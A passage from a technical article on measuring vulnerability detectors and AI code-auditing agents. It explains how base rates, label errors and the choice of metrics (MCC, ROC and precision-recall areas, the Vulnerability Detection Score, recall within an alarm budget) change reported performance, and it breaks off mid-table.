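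A doctor who uses the test sees different patients from those in the study. If 30% of the cancers are advanced, and half of the patients without cancer have the other illness, sensitivity is 63.5% and the false-positive rate is 11%, so the likelihood ratio is less than 6. If a tenth of the patients have cancer, precision is 39%, not the 84% calculated from the study's rates.

The test itself is the same in both settings. Each of its error rates is an average over different kinds of patients, and the mix has changed. The same is true of a tool that screens code:

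f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of safe units that are of the first kind, and f₁ is the tool's false-positive rate on that kind. Sensitivity is a similar average over kinds of flaw.

Safe code in a test set is usually one of three kinds: ordinary code, most of which does nothing that would worry a reviewer; patched twins, which are vulnerable functions after developers have fixed them, often by changing a line or two; or code written to look dangerous but made safe by a less visible safeguard. A tool's false-positive rate can be very different for each kind.

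### Test sets that flattered the detectors

Early deep-learning detectors often learned from artificial examples, such as short programs written to demonstrate one flaw. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four detectors on functions from real projects, including the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system. The developers of one, VulDeePecker, had reported a precision of 86.9%. On real code its precision was 11.12%, rising to only 17.68% after it was retrained on real code. Some of the drop may come from a lower base rate, but the paper also found that the detectors relied on irrelevant features, such as particular variable names, and that up to 68% of the examples in earlier data sets were duplicates.

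With real code, it is hard to decide which functions are vulnerable. Most large collections start from commits that fixed a known vulnerability, and label every function a commit changed as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. But developers often tidy up other functions in the same commit, and those functions get the vulnerable label too. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three reviewers check samples of 50 "vulnerable" functions and combined the results with those of an earlier study. In six of the seven existing collections, only 24% to 60% of the vulnerable labels were right. In some collections, up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also had exact copies in the training data.

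Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, by merging four of the existing ones and removing duplicates. They kept a vulnerable label only if one of these was true:

- The function was the only one that the commit changed.
- The flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, named the function.
- The entry named the file, and the function was the only one in it that the commit changed.

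In the samples checked, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the other two were right. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, a base rate of 3%. Models are trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%, so they cannot learn from later fixes.

StarCoder2, an open model for code, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul, one of the older collections. A version trained on BigVul's faulty labels scored only 3.09% on PrimeVul, a drop the abstract highlights. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 18.05%.

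PrimeVul's lower base rate explains only a small part of the difference. Judging from the accuracy and F1 scores of the five models tested on BigVul, between 4% and 7% of its test functions were vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul. If StarCoder2's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have fallen only to 55–60%. The rest of the fall came from higher error rates on PrimeVul's examples, which are cleaner and newer and have no copies in the training data.

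Vulnerabilities in the same project can even look easy to detect in one data set and nearly impossible in another. In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on nine data sets, which had between 1 and 297 safe functions for each vulnerable one. Two of the sets came from FFmpeg, a program for processing video. The table shows the results for one of the models, CodeBERT.

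| FFmpeg data set | Vulnerable share | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 51% | 62% | 49% | 1.3 |
| Lin2018 | 3.7% | 36% | 0.12% | about 300 |

The second likelihood ratio is very imprecise because it depends on a single false alarm, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. CodeBERT was trained separately on each set, and a model trained on few flaws learns to flag less code. The labels also differ. Ding and colleagues found that only 24% of the vulnerable labels were correct in a collection that includes the Devign functions. If three-quarters of the functions labeled vulnerable are safe, even an excellent detector will appear unable to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

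Another weakness of the sets with realistic base rates is that they contain few flaws. On functions from Asterisk, a telephone system, CodeBERT was 99.77% accurate but found only four of nine vulnerable functions. On Pidgin, a chat program, it raised no false alarms and found three of five, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 15% to 95%. One of the flaws it missed was of a type that did not appear in its training data, and several methods of correcting for the shortage of vulnerable examples did not help it find that flaw. An auditor should therefore check both the number and the types of flaws in a test set.

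### One model with two false-positive rates

PrimeVul's results also show how much the choice of safe code matters. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 imply that the version trained on PrimeVul found about 85 of 695 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 160 of 25,216 safe ones. These counts give a false-positive rate of about 0.6% and a likelihood ratio of about 19.

Ding and colleagues also scored StarCoder2 on 564 pairs from the test set, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80% of their text. The model flagged only the vulnerable function in 2.30% of the pairs, only the patched one in 1.24% and both in 8.16%. Its recall on the pairs was therefore 10.5% (2.30% + 8.16%) and its false-positive rate was 9.4% (1.24% + 8.16%), which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The patched functions were about 2% of the safe functions in the test set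 but accounted for about a third of the false alarms.

A flag from StarCoder2 was therefore good evidence that a function was the kind that tends to have flaws, but almost no evidence that the flaw was still there. Such flags could help an auditor decide which parts of a large project to read first, but would not help much with checking whether a developer's fix had worked.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of safe code in tests covering seven programming languages. In the balanced set, the safe functions are patched versions of the vulnerable ones. In the imbalanced set, 16.8% of the functions are vulnerable, and the safe functions have no security-related changes in their history. The table includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GRACE, two of the methods tested without extra training. GRACE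 adds information about the code's structure to a model's prompt.

| Model or method | Safe examples | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | all safe functions in PrimeVul | 12% | 0.6% | 19 |
| StarCoder2 | patched twins | 10.5% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | unchanged functions | 62% | 50% | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | patched twins | 62% | 65% | 0.9 |
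| GRACE | unchanged functions | 16% | 8% | 1.9 |
| GRACE | patched twins | 17% | 15% | 1.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GRACE each had nearly the same recall on both sets, but a higher false-positive rate on patched twins. Both models are old and performed poorly on both sets. Newer models may do better on patched twins, but an auditor still needs to know which kind of safe code a vendor used.

Using unchanged functions as the safe examples can also make a tool look better than it is, because the vulnerable examples all come from code that developers later changed. A model trained on these examples may partly learn to recognise code that tends to get changed. One version of GPT-4o that Shu and colleagues trained this way raised 3 false alarms on 5,032 safe functions. Its precision was 97%, though it found only 8% of the vulnerable functions. Even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the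 same on the code to be screened, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 12%.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, released a test of the hardest kind of safe code, the Deception Benchmark, and described it in *The state of AI for security*. The benchmark has 9,695 scored samples in 16 programming languages, and about half of the samples are vulnerable. A typical safe sample puts a user's input into a database query, which often allows an attack, but prevents the input from running as a command. In 2,707 of the samples, whether the code is vulnerable depends on the surrounding system. For example, a network rule might block an attack that the code alone appears to allow.

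AWS tested 12 models with two prompts, a direct question about whether the code was vulnerable and a request for a proof of exploit. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Prompt | False-positive rate | Flaws missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | direct | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% | 1.3 |
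| Claude Opus 5 | direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% | 6.6 |

With the direct prompt, most models flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. Asking for a proof of exploit reduced false alarms for every model but made them all miss more flaws. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum requirement for production use. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Fable models, and the models tested had to answer in one pass, without tools.

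These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary code. AWS tested candidate samples on leading models and discarded those that the models easily got right. The models still caught almost all the remaining vulnerable samples when asked directly, so the filtering seems to have made the safe samples much harder than the vulnerable ones. A model with a false-positive rate of 41.5% on these samples could therefore have a very low rate on a typical project.

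Suppose a tool has Claude Opus 5's error rates from the direct prompt on code that looks dangerous, and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary safe code. The 0.5% figure is only an assumption. By the averaging formula, the tool's precision at a base rate of 0.1% depends on how much of the safe code looks dangerous.

| Share of safe code that looks dangerous | Overall false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
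| 0% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 41.5% | 0.2% |

Even if only 1% of the safe code looks dangerous, that 1% produces almost half of the false alarms. An auditor should therefore compare tools on hard samples like these. To estimate how many alarms a tool will raise, the auditor should instead run it on a random sample of the code it will screen, because that sample will contain about the right share of dangerous-looking code.

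### Two rates that may not carry over equally

Sometimes only one of the two error rates carries over to new code. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) tested six analysers on 653 real contracts, 378 of which were vulnerable. It covered three types of flaw and excluded tools based on large language models, mainly because few would run in an automated test. In the reentrancy test, the analyser Slither found 94 of 95 vulnerable contracts and wrongly flagged 16 of 90 safe ones, giving a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 18%.

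In this test, 85% of Slither's reentrancy alarms were real. Abdelaziz and colleagues reported a precision of 91.9%, but this appears to average the precision of its "vulnerable" verdicts with that of its "safe" ones. Neither figure applies to deployed contracts. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the flaw in 0.024% of contracts, and at that rate Slither's error rates imply a precision of 0.13%. In that earlier study, reviewers confirmed 0.16% of the alarms from five detectors together. The similarity between 0.13% and 0.16% may be partly luck, but it suggests that the false-positive rate from the 90 safe contracts is realistic.

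The 99% recall is harder to believe. To check the reentrancy labels, Abdelaziz and colleagues looked for functions that send money with a particular command before updating the contract's records. Analysers detect much the same pattern, so the test could omit vulnerable contracts that don't fit it. The five detectors in Zheng and colleagues' study missed recent real attacks entirely. Slither's recall in the newer test is best read as its recall on the textbook form of the flaw.

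### Benchmarks that count only the flaws found

Some tests of AI auditors have no safe units. The best known is EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks, of which detection is the closest to screening. In that task, an agent reads all the code from a past audit and writes a report, and a language model then judges whether each known flaw appears in it. The score is recall on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them from audit contests, though the version that other researchers tested had 120 flaws.

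If an agent reports anything beyond the known flaws, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is a false alarm or a flaw the human auditors missed, so extra findings do not affect the score. An agent that lists 500 suspicions scores the same as one that lists five if both lists include the same known flaws. Recall is useful for ruling out weak tools, but it is only one of the two rates in the precision formula.

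*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which tested 26 combinations of models and agent software in early 2026, warns that its own tests don't penalise false positives either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall, at 47.5%. About 36 of the 40 audits were old enough for the models to have seen the published findings in training, so the researchers added 22 attacks from after the models' release. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the highest recall on these, finding the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases in which its report could be graded.

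The ranking changed between the two sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on the audits but last on the attacks, with 6 of 20. There were too few cases, and mostly only one run per configuration, for an auditor to choose between models based on these scores.

The same researchers asked five agents to exploit each of the 22 flaws, allowing six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recently robbed contracts. The two teams used different attacks and agent software, so the failures probably reflect the set-up as well as the models.

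### When the label is wrong and the tool is right

Human audits miss flaws, so an alarm that a benchmark counts as false may point to a real flaw. Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, describes a test in which the audit firm Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight of its past audits, whose reports listed 61 serious flaws. Of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, an average of 4.5 matched the human report and about 1.1 were serious flaws that the auditors had missed. The agents themselves rated the rest as minor. Precision is 45% if only matches with the human report count as correct, and 56% if the new serious flaws count too.

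Altogether, the agents found 32 (52%) of the 61 flaws that human auditors had reported, and 16 new ones. If the agents also found 52% of the flaws that the auditors had missed, then the auditors missed about 30, and there were about 92 flaws in total. By this rough estimate, the auditors' reports contained only two-thirds of the serious flaws.

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which they probably were not. Some flaws are hard for both people and agents to find, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. The total would be lower if the agents were especially good at finding flaws that people overlook. All eight audits predate Dedaub's own use of AI, and Mansouri ran each agent only once.

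Labels can also mark code as vulnerable when it isn't exploitable. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts and publishes widely used contract code, reviewed part of EVMbench and judged that at least four of its "high severity" flaws were not exploitable. One supposedly let a customer cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the customer's address from the order, and the contract rejects attempts to cancel an order with no address. An agent that correctly ignored this supposed flaw would lose a point.

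When vulnerable units are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly change a tool's score. Suppose a test set has 10,000 contracts, 10 of them vulnerable. A tool flags 8 of the 10 and 8 safe contracts, so its true precision is 50%. The table shows what a researcher would measure with different mistakes in the labels.

| Mistake in the labels | Wrong labels | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
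| None | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Four vulnerable contracts labelled safe, three of which the tool flags | 4 | 31% | 83% |
| Ten safe contracts labelled vulnerable, none of which the tool flags | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Four safe contracts labelled vulnerable, all of which the tool flags | 4 | 75% | 86% |

In every row, at least 99.9% of the labels are right. With the labels in the second row, even a perfect tool would have a measured precision of only 60%, because it would flag ten contracts and four of them would count as false alarms. If half of the 10,000 contracts were vulnerable, the same four labeling mistakes would lower its measured precision only to 99.9%.

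The mistakes in the last row are the most dangerous for a buyer, because they make the tool look more accurate than it is. They can occur when the same code fools both the tool and the people or programs that assign the labels. The risk is especially high when the labels come from other analysers, as they did in Ince and colleagues' test of Detect Llama.

To handle uncertain labels, AWS had several reviewers judge each sample independently and moved disputed samples out of the scored set. A human check of 100 scored samples then found no errors, so by the rule of three the error rate is probably below 3%. Excluding disputed samples makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes the code on which experts disagree, which an auditor can't avoid.

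### Review a sample of alarms and a sample of passes

To check a tool's results without relabelling the whole test set, an auditor can draw one random sample of the alarms and another of the units that the tool passed. Reviewers then examine both samples in mixed order, without knowing the tool's verdicts or the original labels. If they knew the verdicts, they might look harder for flaws in the code that the tool had flagged.

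The share of sampled alarms that the reviewers confirm estimates the tool's precision. Suppose the vendor's tool raises 575 alarms on 10,000 contracts, and the reviewers confirm 14 of 100 alarms chosen at random. The estimated precision is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%. That implies about 50 to 130 real findings among the 575 alarms.

The sample has to come from all the alarms, including those the original labels count as real. If reviewers recheck only the alarms labeled false, they may find some that are real, but they will miss any that were wrongly labeled real, so measured precision can only rise.

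The sample of passed units is used to estimate what the tool misses, but it has to be much larger. If 20 of the 9,425 passed contracts are vulnerable, a random 300 will contain none of them about half the time. Even if reviewers find no flaws in those 300, up to 1% of the passed contracts, or 94, could still be vulnerable. If the tool found 80 vulnerable contracts, its recall could be as low as 46%. Reviewing 3,000 passed contracts would probably turn up about six vulnerable ones and narrow the range for recall to between roughly 66% and 92%, but few auditors could take on that much work.

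Reviewers can save time by focusing on contracts that the first tool passed but a different tool flags. If the second tool flags 400 of these contracts and reviewers find six flaws in a random 200, they can estimate that the first tool missed about 12 flaws among the 400. The total could be higher, because this approach does not count flaws in contracts that both tools passed.

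## Choose figures that stay informative when vulnerabilities are rare

Even with perfect labels, the ranking of two tools can depend on the measure an auditor uses to compare them. In an invented example, scanner A has the vendor's error rates, 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Scanner B finds only 50% of vulnerable contracts but wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe ones. If 10 of 10,000 contracts are vulnerable, A finds 8 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, while B finds 5 and raises about 10.

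### Two scanners, eight measures

Youden's index is recall minus the false-positive rate, s − f. It is 0 for a tool with no skill and 1 for a perfect one. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the tool's verdicts correlate with the labels, and it is also 0 for no skill and 1 for a perfect tool.

Two other measures suit tools that give each unit a score, which a user can turn into a verdict by choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable unit scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so a tool that scores at random gets 0.5. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. A tool that scores at random gets an area equal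 to the base rate.

Scanners A and B give only verdicts, so in the table, the contracts each one flags tie for first place and the rest tie for last. The ROC area is then (1 + s − f) / 2, a formula *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* also gives.

| Measure | A at 50% | B at 50% | A at 1% | B at 1% | A at 0.1% | B at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 94.99% | 99.85% |
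| F1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 94.1% | 99.8% | 13.9% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 33.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 500 | 16 | 500 | 16 | 500 |
| Youden's index | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ROC area | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Scanner A does better on the first four measures when half of the contracts are vulnerable, and B does better when few are. The two scanners tie on accuracy at a base rate of about 14%, on MCC at 10% and on F1 at 7.5%. At every base rate, B does better on precision and the likelihood ratio, and A does better on Youden's index and the ROC area.

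A stable ranking can still be the wrong one for an auditor. Youden's index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. In 10,000 contracts with ten flaws, a point of recall is a tenth of a flaw and a point of false positives is about 100 false alarms, so one more flaw found offsets nearly a thousand false alarms. A finds three more flaws but raises about 490 more false alarms, or 163 per extra flaw, so it ranks well ahead on the index.

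The likelihood ratio has the opposite weakness, because a tool can achieve a high ratio by flagging almost nothing. A tool that flags 1% of vulnerable contracts and 0.001% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, twice B's, but misses 99% of the vulnerable ones.

Accuracy is misleading at a base rate of 0.1%, because a rule that flags nothing gets 99.9% right and beats even B. Guo and colleagues give the example of a CodeBERT model with a reported accuracy above 60% that missed 70% of the vulnerable code. They conclude that precision, recall and F1 are more informative than accuracy or the false-positive rate. That is reasonable for describing results on one test set, where false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% both look excellent. But an auditor needs the false-positive rate to predict precision on other code. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising B's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would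 cut its precision from 33% to 5%.

### The case for Matthews correlation and the case against it

MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of yes-or-no answers, the labels and the verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC over F1 and accuracy because a classifier must do well on both classes to get a high MCC. In one of its examples, 91 of 100 cases are positive. The classifier finds 90 of them but also flags all nine negatives. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure instead of the ROC area. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites recent experiments on imbalanced data in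 which MCC and precision–recall summaries were often more reliable than accuracy or the ROC area alone.

The example with 91 positives is the reverse of vulnerability screening. When flaws are rare, nearly every contract that a tool passes is safe, and MCC is close to a simpler expression:

MCC ≈ √(precision × (s − f))

F1 also combines precision with recall, so it often gives an auditor much the same information as MCC. At a base rate of 0.1%, B's MCC is 0.41 and its F1 is 0.40. But A's MCC of 0.11 is well above its F1 of 0.03, because one very low component reduces the square root of a product less than it reduces a harmonic mean.

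*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reports that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and concludes that it is unsuitable for such data. In the table, A's MCC also falls, from 0.76 to 0.11, while its error rates stay fixed. Whether this is a defect depends on what MCC is used for. A's alarms are less trustworthy when flaws are rare, but A is no worse at telling vulnerable contracts from safe ones.

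MCC's supporters accept much of this. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) describe a test for an illness that affects one person in a thousand. The test has 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its MCC is only 0.136, although someone who tests positive is 19 times as likely to be ill as they were before the test. They warn readers not to take such a score to mean that the test is close to random guessing.

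They also advise against comparing MCC across data sets. In their example, one classifier gets 70% of each class right on a balanced set and has an MCC of 0.4. A better one gets 80% of each class right on a set with 5% positives but has an MCC of 0.3. An auditor who compares MCC scores that two vendors measured on their own test sets could easily choose the worse tool.

Another objection is that, of two systems with the same value of s − f, MCC gives a higher score to the one whose verdicts are split less evenly between flagged and unflagged code. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this and treats it as arbitrary. When flaws are rare, the higher-scoring tool is usually the one that flags less, which may suit a busy reviewer. But the formula fixes how much flagging less counts, regardless of how much time the reviewer has.

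Label errors can also give a worthless classifier a high MCC. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that guessed by coin flip and compared it with labels that were wrong 30% of the time, always in cases where the coin was wrong too. If half of the cases are positive, the measured MCC works out at 0.6. Switching to another measure doesn't solve this problem. In another of Foody's simulations, a classifier with a true likelihood ratio of 4 appeared to have one as high as 909.

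The claim that MCC is "generally regarded" as a balanced measure is often repeated but poorly sourced. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) traces the wording to three anonymous Wikipedia editors. MCC is still a reasonable single score for tools tested on the same units at a realistic base rate, but it has the same limits as F1 in that setting.

### The dispute over ROC and precision–recall curves

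Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots make classifiers look too good when positives are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, it found 500 positives in both cases, but its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, so the share of alarms that were real fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter. The precision–recall curve showed this drop, but the ROC curve did not change.

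They then re-tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One test had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area of the five programs, 0.886, but a precision–recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but about twice the precision–recall area, 0.106. An experimenter who could check only the top-ranked candidates might well choose MiRFinder despite its lower ROC area.

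McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that many researchers have drawn from such results, that the precision–recall area is better whenever positives are rare. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight false alarms. For each vulnerable unit, set the threshold at that unit's score, and let f be the share of safe units above it and q the share of all units above it. Averaging over the vulnerable units gives:

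ROC area = 1 − average of f

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / q)

Near the top of the ranking, q is tiny, so a false alarm there lowers the precision–recall area much more than one further down. For example, a tool might rank 1,000 contracts and place the two vulnerable ones 2nd and 501st. Moving the higher one up a place raises the precision–recall area, calculated as average precision, from 0.25 to 0.50, while doing the same for the lower one leaves it at 0.25 after rounding. Each move raises the ROC area by 0.0005.

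McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare positives are. They recommend the ROC area when nobody yet knows how people will use a model, or when a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm. They recommend the precision–recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top candidates will get a follow-up, as when a laboratory picks molecules for costly trials.

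They also prove that, under certain conditions, the area under the precision–recall curve favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by this measure helped the 5% group at the expense of the 1% group. The effect on real data was milder and mixed. This suggests that a developer who uses the measure to tune a scanner on both new and mature projects could improve it mostly on the new ones, if vulnerabilities are more common there.

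Papers often state the rule without support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply directly to Saito and Rehmsmeier in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They point out that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision at each point on an ROC curve. The area under a precision–recall curve, by contrast, applies only to the base rate at which it was measured. They tried subtracting the no-skill level from this area, dividing the area by that level, and rescaling it, but none of these adjustments made results from different data sets comparable. They suggest comparing classifiers on their highest-scoring cases by measuring only the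 part of the ROC area where the false-positive rate is low, and use 10% as the limit.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic. Their advice differs partly because Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss what a plot shows a reader, while McDermott and colleagues discuss which area to use for choosing a model. An auditor with little time for false alarms is in a similar position to the laboratory picking molecules, so the precision–recall area is the better choice. But the test set must have a realistic base rate, since A's precision–recall area falls from 0.88 when half the contracts are vulnerable to 0.01 when one in a thousand is. Both areas also include thresholds that no auditor would use, and even the 10% limit would allow about 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 contracts. Comparing tools at a false-positive rate the auditor could accept is more useful.

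### PrimeVul's Vulnerability Detection Score

Ding and colleagues took this approach with PrimeVul, their cleaned collection of functions. Their Vulnerability Detection Score is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its false-positive rate is at most 0.5%, so lower is better. On PrimeVul's test set, this means raising the model's threshold until it flags at most 126 of the 25,216 safe functions, then counting how many of the 695 vulnerable ones it misses.

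The five open models that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul had these scores:

| Model | F1 | Vulnerability Detection Score | Flaws found, of 695 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 20.86% | 88.78% | 78 |
| UniXcoder | 21.43% | 89.21% | 75 |
| StarCoder2 | 18.05% | 89.64% | 72 |
| CodeT5 | 19.70% | 89.93% | 70 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 19.61% | 91.51% | 59 |

All five models missed about nine in ten flaws, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

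The Vulnerability Detection Score can rank models differently from F1. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of the five models but missed 69% of the flaws at the 0.5% false-positive limit. UniXcoder's F1 was about three percentage points lower, but it missed only 62%. In another experiment, a change to UniXcoder's training raised its F1 on PrimeVul from 21.43% to 24.46% but made its Vulnerability Detection Score slightly worse, from 89.21% to 90.50%.

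Later work on PrimeVul still uses F1 for headline results. In *Learning to Focus*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) present FocusVul, which selects the lines most likely to matter before a model judges a function. They report that it improved F1 by 164% on average. A rise in F1 from 5% to 13% would be a 160% improvement, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether reviewers could handle the alarms.

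The limit of 0.5% is also too loose for very rare flaws. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable and a tool finds half of the flaws at that limit, it raises 5 real alarms and 50 false ones per 10,000 contracts, so about 9% of its alarms are real. Ding and colleagues made the limit adjustable and acknowledged that the acceptable rate varies. The next table keeps recall at 50% and tightens the limit.

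| Limit on the false-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 contracts | Precision at a 0.1% base rate | Safe PrimeVul functions a tool may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 9% | 126 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% | 25 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% | 2 |

Tighter limits on the false-alarm rate need larger test sets. At a limit of 0.05%, the threshold depends on only 12 false alarms, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.08%. At 0.01%, the threshold depends on two false alarms, so even PrimeVul is too small.

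The score also requires a threshold that the researcher can adjust. Many language models only answer yes or no, and Ding and colleagues gave no Vulnerability Detection Score for GPT-4. Scanner A has no adjustable threshold either, and its false-positive rate is ten times the limit. Discarding nine in ten of its alarms at random would lower the rate to 0.5%, but A would then miss 92% of the flaws, compared with 50% for B, which already meets the limit.

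### Recall within a fixed number of reviewed alarms

If a tool ranks its findings, an auditor can instead set the limit as the number of alarms, K, that reviewers have time to check. Recall within a budget is then the share of all vulnerable units that appear among the first K alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier mention a related measure, ROC50, which counts the real findings that come before the 50th false one.

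The number of alarms a reviewer has time to check can determine whether A or B is the better choice. Suppose 10,000 contracts contain ten flaws and the reviewer can check 50 alarms. B raises only 15, so the reviewer can check them all and find five flaws. A raises about 508 alarms without ranking them, and a random 50 would contain less than one real flaw on average. The reviewer would find more flaws with A than with B only by checking more than about 320 alarms.

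Taking the first 50 alarms from a test set works only if that set has the same size and base rate as the batch to be screened. In a set where half the contracts are vulnerable, the first 50 alarms could all be real and recall could still be low, simply because there are so many flaws to find. An auditor can instead choose the threshold at which the expected number of alarms in the real batch of N units matches the budget:

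N × (πs + (1 − π)f) = K

The recall at that threshold is the figure to report. If the maximum is 50 alarms per 10,000 contracts and the base rate is 0.1%, a tool that finds half of the flaws can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.45%, close to PrimeVul's limit.

Language models often label findings only as high, medium or low severity, which leaves many ties. If 200 findings are "high" and the reviewer can check 50, the result depends on which 50 come first. The developers should choose the order before the test or report the average result over random orders.

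### Reports with no true negatives

When an agent writes an open-ended report, there are no true negatives to count, so the false-positive rate, accuracy, Youden's index, MCC and the ROC area are undefined. Precision and recall on known flaws are still available, but precision depends on how many flaws the code contains.

To predict the number of false alarms on other code, an auditor can divide them by the amount of code reviewed. Suppose an agent reviews 20 contracts with 8,000 lines and ten known flaws. It reports 30 findings, and reviewers match 6 to known flaws and reject 24. Recall is 60%, precision is 20%, and the agent raised 1.2 false alarms per contract, or 3 per thousand lines. If d is the number of flaws per thousand lines and a is the number of false alarms per thousand lines, then:

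precision = ds / (ds + a)

In 100,000 lines of audited code with five remaining flaws, d is 0.05. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the agent would find three flaws and raise 300 false alarms, so its precision would be 1%.

Before counting false alarms, reviewers should merge findings that describe the same mistake and decide how to treat those they can't confirm or rule out. False alarms per line of code are more informative than false alarms per contract when contracts vary greatly in length. But if an agent reports about 30 findings however much code it receives, false alarms per run would predict the workload better. Running the agent on a small project and a large one would help show which rate to use.

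### A minimum reporting set

Most of these measures are quick to calculate if a developer publishes the four counts. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that the counts can also be calculated from both error rates, the base rate and the total number of units. Publishing the counts directly avoids rounding errors, which matter when a false-positive rate is close to zero.

A report on Scanner B might contain the following, assuming its developers tested it on 200 vulnerable contracts and 10,000 safe ones.

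| Item | Scanner B |
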